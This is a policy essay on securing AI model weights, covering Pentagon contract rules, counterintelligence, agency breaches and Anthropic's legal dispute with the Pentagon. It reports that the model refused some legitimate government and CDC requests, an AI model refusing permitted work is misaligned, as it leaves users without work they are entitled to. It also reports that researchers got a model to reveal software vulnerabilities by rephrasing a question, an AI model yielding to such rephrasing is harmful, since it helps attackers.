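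Section 1513 could change this. According to the text in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the section covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires and "all associated components" involved in developing and deploying it, explicitly including source code, model weights, training data, and the methods used to build the system. It applies to companies that develop or store such technology, as well as those that run it for the military.

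On a natural reading, this covers the developer's own copy of the weights. If OpenAI sells the Pentagon a model that it also sells to the public, both copies have the same weights, so a thief could steal OpenAI's copy if only the military one were guarded. The training cluster would probably be covered too, at least while it holds the weights, code or data behind a model the Pentagon has acquired.

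There are several ways the coverage could turn out narrower:

- **The next model.** A model still in training is not yet something the Pentagon has acquired, although it may be what a spy wants most. It would benefit if it were on the same well-guarded servers as the current one, but a developer could keep them apart.
- **Tuned versions.** A company that sells the government a specially trained model, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, might argue that the Pentagon acquired only that version. The original model seems to be a component of it, but the Pentagon could accept the argument to avoid slowing the company down.
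- **Indirect sales.** The section applies to companies that have an agreement with the Pentagon. A developer that supplied its model only through Palantir might fall outside it unless the Pentagon made Palantir pass the requirements on.
- **Employees.** The framework must cover the risk of insiders, but Congress mentioned only the Pentagon's own workforce. The Pentagon could extend this to developers' staff, and it would be odd not to, since a researcher at the company is much better placed to steal the weights.

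Congress also told the Pentagon to tailor the rules as narrowly as practicable to the technology each company handles and what the company does with it. The section would have very little effect on Meta, because Meta publishes Llama's weights and contractors can use them without any agreement between Meta and the Pentagon.

The table shows what each measure could protect. The entries for section 1513 assume that the Pentagon eventually writes the rules and interprets them broadly.

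| Measure | Help or duty | Needs a defense contract? | Training clusters and commercial weights | Military copy of the model | Pentagon data held by the developer | Developer's staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 partnerships | Help | No | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible, through vetting |
| NSPM-11 limits on outside control | Duty | Yes | No | Yes, against tampering and shutdown | No | No |
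| Executive Order 14409 | Mostly help | No | Indirectly, through warnings | Yes, through safer government networks | No | No |
| Section 1512 | Duty on the Pentagon | Covers only what the Pentagon uses | No | Yes | No | No |
| Section 1513 | Duty | Yes | Yes, for models the Pentagon acquires | Yes | Yes, if it helped build the system | Unclear |
| Section 6601 | Help | No | Yes, as advice | Yes, as advice | Little | Possibly, as advice |
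| CMMC | Duty | Yes | No, unless they handle Pentagon data | No, because classified networks have their own rules | Yes, if unclassified | Only people who handle the data |
| Clearances | Duty, with access to secret briefings | Usually | Only through better warnings | Yes | Yes, if classified | Only cleared people |
| NSA and Pentagon supplier services | Help | Usually, though NSPM-11 may extend them | Possible, if on the company's network | No | Yes | No |
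| Justice Department task force | Prosecution | No | Only after a crime | Only after a crime | Only after a crime | May deter some insiders |

For now, nearly all the government measures that could protect commercial model weights are voluntary, and most don't require a contract. How to secure the weights is still largely the developer's decision. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should stop treating the labs' security as "a private business decision."

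### What a contract adds

A contractor can currently count on clearances and secret briefings, certification of the computers that hold Pentagon data, rules that protect the military copy of the model's weights, and perhaps better access to the NSA's services. These measures address part of the added exposure fairly well. Background checks cover the employees whom a spy would approach for military secrets, and certification covers some of the data those employees work with. But these requirements mostly don't apply to the developer's main store of weights, where security would have to improve to offset the risk from the extra military copy.

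Contractors may also have an unwritten advantage. An agency that relies on ChatGPT every day has a strong reason to help OpenAI, and its officials already know whom to call. They might warn OpenAI within an hour but take a week to reach a company they have never worked with. If so, some help that is officially open to everyone would reach contractors faster, which should count as a benefit of the contract. But officials who fear that China will steal the best American model have good reason to protect it whoever its customers are.

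A contract's protection is easy to overestimate because any developer can get some government help without one. In an invented example, a foreign service has a 20% chance of stealing a developer's weights if the government does nothing. Help that any developer can get lowers this to 16%, and the extra protection for contractors lowers it to 15%. A contractor's risk falls by a quarter in total, but the contract accounts only for the drop from 16% to 15%, a reduction of about 6%. That is just short of the roughly 7% reduction that the top target in the earlier example needed to break even.

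Strict rules under section 1513 could make a much bigger difference. If they cut the contractor's risk to 10%, the contract's share of the improvement would be 37.5%, enough even for the moderately attractive target in the earlier example. That advantage might not last, because Crowell & Moring expects the rules to influence security standards well beyond the defense industry. If developers without contracts adopted the same standards, their risk would fall too, and a contract would again add little protection.

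## How well government protection has worked, and what it costs

Most of the help the government now offers AI developers is too new to judge. But the agencies that provide it have fought foreign espionage for decades, and their recent record is mixed. Government backing also has drawbacks, and a developer can lose it quickly, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows.

### The July 2026 hearing

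On July 21, 2026, H.R. McMaster, President Trump's national security adviser in his first term, told the House Intelligence Committee that American counterintelligence had fallen far behind. He partly blamed the shift to counterterrorism after September 11, 2001, which drew resources away from tracking China's efforts to place spies in American firms. Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under President George W. Bush, said that China's main spy service would now be looking at frontier AI companies. He argued for rethinking counterintelligence because the government no longer holds all the important secrets.

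These witnesses had left government, so they may not have known about recent secret operations. But their concern crossed party lines. Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, also said that counterintelligence now has to cover many more private companies.

Recent executive orders on quantum computing made the FBI and the intelligence agencies responsible for protecting quantum research from foreign spies. Defense One pointed out that the White House had told national security agencies to help protect advanced AI but, as of July, had not set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework. A developer that suspected a spy might therefore have several agencies to call, but none clearly responsible.

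### Prosecutions and public warnings

The Justice and Commerce Departments created the Disruptive Technology Strike Force in early 2023 to fight technology theft. It had brought 25 criminal cases by the end of 2024. The Trump administration later disbanded it, according to six people cited in the New York Times investigation that IANS reported on.

Twenty-five cases in about two years is roughly one a month, but that doesn't show how much theft the strike force prevented or how many cases involved AI companies. Prosecutors have kept pursuing cases without it. A jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing Google's designs in January 2026, and the former OpenAI engineer is awaiting trial over the hidden recorder. Ding's conviction may discourage other engineers, but it came nearly three years after he stopped copying files, long enough for a competitor to have used them.

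A White House official told the Times that the administration had taken "a series of enforcement, counterintelligence and policy actions" to protect American technology. Some recent operations support this claim. On August 26, authorities seized three internet domains belonging to QTFY, a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group, and cut off access to its main hacking platforms. The same day, the FBI, the NSA and the military's Cyber National Mission Force published technical clues to help other organizations look for the group in their own networks (Kapko, 2026, *Officials disrupt Chinese espionage operation that hit multiple federal agencies*).

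Any company could use those clues, with or without a defense contract, but they came late. The FBI had been investigating QTFY since at least 2019, and the group had been active for more than eight years. According to the agencies' own timeline, their September advisory on distillation appeared nearly two years after the campaigns began, though the White House had issued a warning in April.

The NSA's free services for defense suppliers could be tested by comparing break-ins at suppliers that use them with break-ins at similar suppliers that don't. This would be better than counting the malicious connections the NSA blocks, which would show how active hackers are but not how many break-ins the blocking prevented. Even the comparison could mislead, because careful companies are more likely to sign up.

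### Break-ins at government agencies

A developer that works with the government has to trust government networks with some sensitive information, and hackers have repeatedly broken into those networks. QTFY got into systems at the Departments of Energy, Justice, and Health and Human Services, the Federal Reserve, and NASA. In September 2024 it used previously unknown flaws in Ivanti's software to enter the networks of three Energy Department national laboratories. OpenAI has deployed models at three such laboratories, but Kapko doesn't name the ones QTFY entered, so they may not be the same ones.

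In November 2026, officials disclosed a breach at the CIA and at least two other intelligence agencies. The hackers got into a system that analyzes public and other unclassified material. Investigators don't know who was responsible, but some early signs point to China, according to *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times report carried by The Straits Times.

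The table compares these incidents with three other disruptions that became public in the same month.

| Incident | What hackers reached | Classified material |
|---|---|---|
| QTFY, since 2018 | Networks at several agencies and three national laboratories | Unclear |
| CIA, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and Office of the Director of National Intelligence | Some unclassified information, though it is unclear exactly what | Not at risk, according to people familiar with the breach |
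| FBI crime database | A nationwide database about criminal suspects. President Trump appeared to confirm the hack | The database is for sharing information with state and local police |
| Agriculture Department | Unclear. Some internal applications went offline | Unclear |
| NSA's internal classified network | Nothing, because officials said the outage was not an attack | The network was down for days |

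This is better evidence about unclassified systems than about the classified clouds where military copies of ChatGPT run. It doesn't show that hackers can reach those clouds. Unclassified systems matter to developers too, because GenAI.mil is unclassified and some of what a company tells officials about its next model may be on an ordinary office network. The NSA outage apparently did not involve hackers, but it would still have cut off any AI model that ran only on the affected network.

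Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and acting cyber director, said breaches happen frequently and the FBI hack was no cause for alarm. He is right that a single breach is weak evidence about an agency's overall security. But a developer that shares secrets with an agency has to expect that hackers will sometimes get in.

### What the companies do themselves

The companies have taken their own security measures without waiting for the government to protect them. OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closes off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces," according to Financial Times reporting described by Constantin. Its global head of corporate security spent nearly 24 years at the FBI, and Paul Nakasone, a former head of the NSA, is on its board.

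Anthropic has recruited people from US intelligence agencies to watch for threats among its staff. It also has a national security advisory council, whose members include David Cohen, twice the CIA's deputy director. Meta's Superintelligence Lab has a building that other employees can't enter, and even senior vice presidents need approval to visit.

These measures cover people and offices that most of the government's requirements don't. A researcher who can copy OpenAI's weights may not have a security clearance, but still has to get through the turnstiles. Such barriers do less to stop someone who is already allowed inside, such as the engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's meeting room.

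Defense contracts probably explain some of the steps. A cleared company must run a program to detect insider threats, so Anthropic and OpenAI would have needed something similar for their classified work. Former intelligence officials can also help a company win government customers, which gives it a reason to appoint them other than catching spies. OpenAI's security chief joined in August 2025, two months after the company won its Pentagon award.

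Meta is the best evidence that most of these security improvements would have happened anyway. It does little defense work, but its restrictions on visitors sound at least as strict as OpenAI's. Anthropic was still describing strict vetting and insider monitoring in November, more than eight months after the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. All of these companies have valuable technology to protect, and any of them could have learned from the theft at Google. The contracts may have led companies to adopt some measures sooner, but those that would have protected themselves anyway can't credit defense work for the whole improvement.

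### The two uses Anthropic refused

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon told the company to drop all its usage restrictions and allow the military "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans had always been in its policy for military users, and the Pentagon had given the company a Top Secret clearance while the bans were in force.

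Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* argued that current models weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. It called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

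The Pentagon answered that elected leaders and military commanders should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. In January, Defense Secretary Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic had proposed that the military call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its bans. If that is what Anthropic meant, the Pentagon had good reason to object, because an officer under attack can't wait for a company's approval.

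Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms or be labeled a supply-chain risk. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to treat Anthropic as essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Agencies with no part in the dispute, including the Treasury and the State Department, began cutting the company off. On March 4 Michael was still exchanging contract language with Amodei and wrote that the two sides were "very close."

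### What the courts decided

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California put the government's measures on hold in March and ruled against most of them on August 27. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for publicly criticizing it and had given the company no fair chance to respond beforehand. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect.

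The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit was more willing to defer to the Pentagon. When it refused to suspend the other designation in April, it described the harm to Anthropic as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company," according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It weighed this against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during a war.

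On September 25 the same court upheld that designation by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems was a national security risk, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. It decided that the Pentagon had acted because of an essential contract term, not because of Anthropic's support for AI regulation, and that the company had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object.

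Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, the law does not let the Pentagon ban a supplier for openly setting limits on its product and honestly enforcing them, ABC News reported.

Anthropic had said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had never affected a government mission. This can be true even though Claude sometimes refused government requests. In one incident, the ordinary commercial model refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The majority was right that a refusal at the wrong moment could hurt a military operation. But the government could have addressed that risk by testing the model thoroughly or buying another one, without telling contractors to stop all business with Anthropic.

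The two rulings involve different laws, so the later one did not cancel the earlier one. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work on those systems, but Lin's decision against the government's wider measures was still in effect when the appeals court ruled. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the court had not decided by November 20, according to Morse.

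The ruling could also affect other companies. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* describes Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Vincent's *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* (2026) reports a warning from a bipartisan group of 17 former officials that the ruling will "threaten all defense contractors." CCIA, a technology trade association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling broadens what can count as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain.

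Thayer (2026) sides with the government in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Thayer accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business. The Pentagon also had the simpler option of ending its business with Amodei's company, since he had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

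The Pentagon relied on Claude but still replaced it within about seven months. By mid-June it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work to other models. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that users of the Maven battlefield software liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better and found Grok much faster, though he had an obvious reason to praise the replacements. The migration shows that being hard to replace protects a supplier only for a while.

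### The June order on foreign nationals

Anthropic had a second clash with the government in June. The Commerce Department told it to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order covered people "whether inside or outside the United States," according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, and it announced the shutdown on June 12.

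The trigger was reportedly a discovery by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors. According to Roytburg (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO pitch has a new problem*, they got Fable to reveal software vulnerabilities by rephrasing a question, and took the finding to the White House. The government's concern was reasonable, since a foreign hacker might have used the same trick.

Anthropic replied that the vulnerabilities were minor and that rival models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability to find vulnerabilities a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. Companies also use such models to fix their own software, so the shutdown hurt defenders as well as attackers.

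The restrictions lasted 18 days. The Commerce Department lifted them on June 30 after a review, according to *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026).

The order was an export control that the Commerce Department could have imposed on a developer that had never worked for the military, so it is weak evidence about the downsides of defense contracts. Hegseth did connect the order with the earlier dispute, writing that each passing day proved the Pentagon right to have thrown Anthropic out. Having the NSA as a user did not spare the company, and parts of the agency also lost access to Mythos 5, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

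### Whether Anthropic lost protection as well as revenue

Anthropic feared that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defense-related revenue, and would reduce its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted it with worries about the designation. Neither the forecasts nor the inquiries measure actual losses, and Lin's order in March limited the immediate damage. The company still listed its shares in November.

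Anthropic may not have lost much protection. Any willing company can join the security partnerships that Trump ordered in June, and prosecutors can bring a case whether or not the victim has a government contract. In September the NSA, the FBI and CISA named Claude among the models that Chinese companies were copying, so they were still publicly defending Anthropic's technology six months after the designation. Anthropic also told the court that it was often in contact with several agencies about how to use Mythos.

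Anthropic may have lost the services that the NSA offers only to defense suppliers. It is unclear whether it kept its Top Secret clearance. It may also have lost goodwill among officials, who might hesitate to help a company that the president has called "radical left," or respond to it more slowly. A foreign government could also expect a milder American response to an attack on a company that Washington has denounced, though the September advisory suggests that relying on this would be risky.

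Losing a contract also removes protection faster than it removes danger, because employees still know what they learned. In an earlier invented example, strict contract rules cut a developer's yearly risk of theft from 16% to 10%. Suppose the developer also has a one-in-four chance of losing that protection and returning to a 16% risk, while spies remain as interested as before. Its average risk is then 0.75 × 10% + 0.25 × 16%, or 11.5%. That is a reduction of about 28%, less than the 31% the moderately attractive target needed to break even.

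This example may be too pessimistic, because a developer that has moved its weights to better-guarded servers can leave them there after the contract ends. The government can more easily withdraw intelligence briefings.

### Limits on foreign staff

The government normally gives security clearances only to US citizens, so a developer can't put even its best engineers on a classified project if they are foreign. The June order went much further and, read literally, would have kept Anthropic's foreign employees from using the two models they may have helped build.

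Companies now have to plan for similar orders. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need internal controls to check AI users' nationality. A developer that can tell its American users from its foreign ones might be able to keep a model running for the Americans, but it would have to collect more personal information from everyone.

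The government defends such limits by arguing that a foreign state can pressure its own citizens abroad, sometimes through their families. But a nationality rule also excludes many honest researchers, and it would not have stopped the American officials who sold information to fake consulting companies linked to China. Fear of spies can also affect American employees. Some technology companies have discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad, according to IANS.

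### Slower work

Working on government systems can be very slow. A US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems, though this is one person's estimate. The official couldn't build AI agents on GenAI.mil or use it inside an email inbox. Some of these features may come later, but developers' engineers could face similar limits when they support military users.

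Approval also takes time, as with Anthropic's 18-month vetting and the testing of each new military version of Claude. These checks add some security, but if a developer improves its public model every few months, its military customers may be using an old one.

### Secrecy

Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the government's measures are necessary or effective. The Pentagon's whole rationale for designating Anthropic was in a four-page memo, and the company saw the documents behind the formal decision only after it sued. Chris Wysopal, a security executive who signed the letter about Fable, complained that there was "nothing open and public" about how the government judged the model's danger.

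Officials have good reasons to keep some details secret. A published account of how to make Fable reveal vulnerabilities would help hackers, and a full description of a classified network would help anyone trying to break into it. But secrecy can also leave other companies exposed. If a spy used a flaw in common software to steal a model's weights from a classified network, officials might classify the details of the theft, and another developer could keep using the software without knowing about the flaw.
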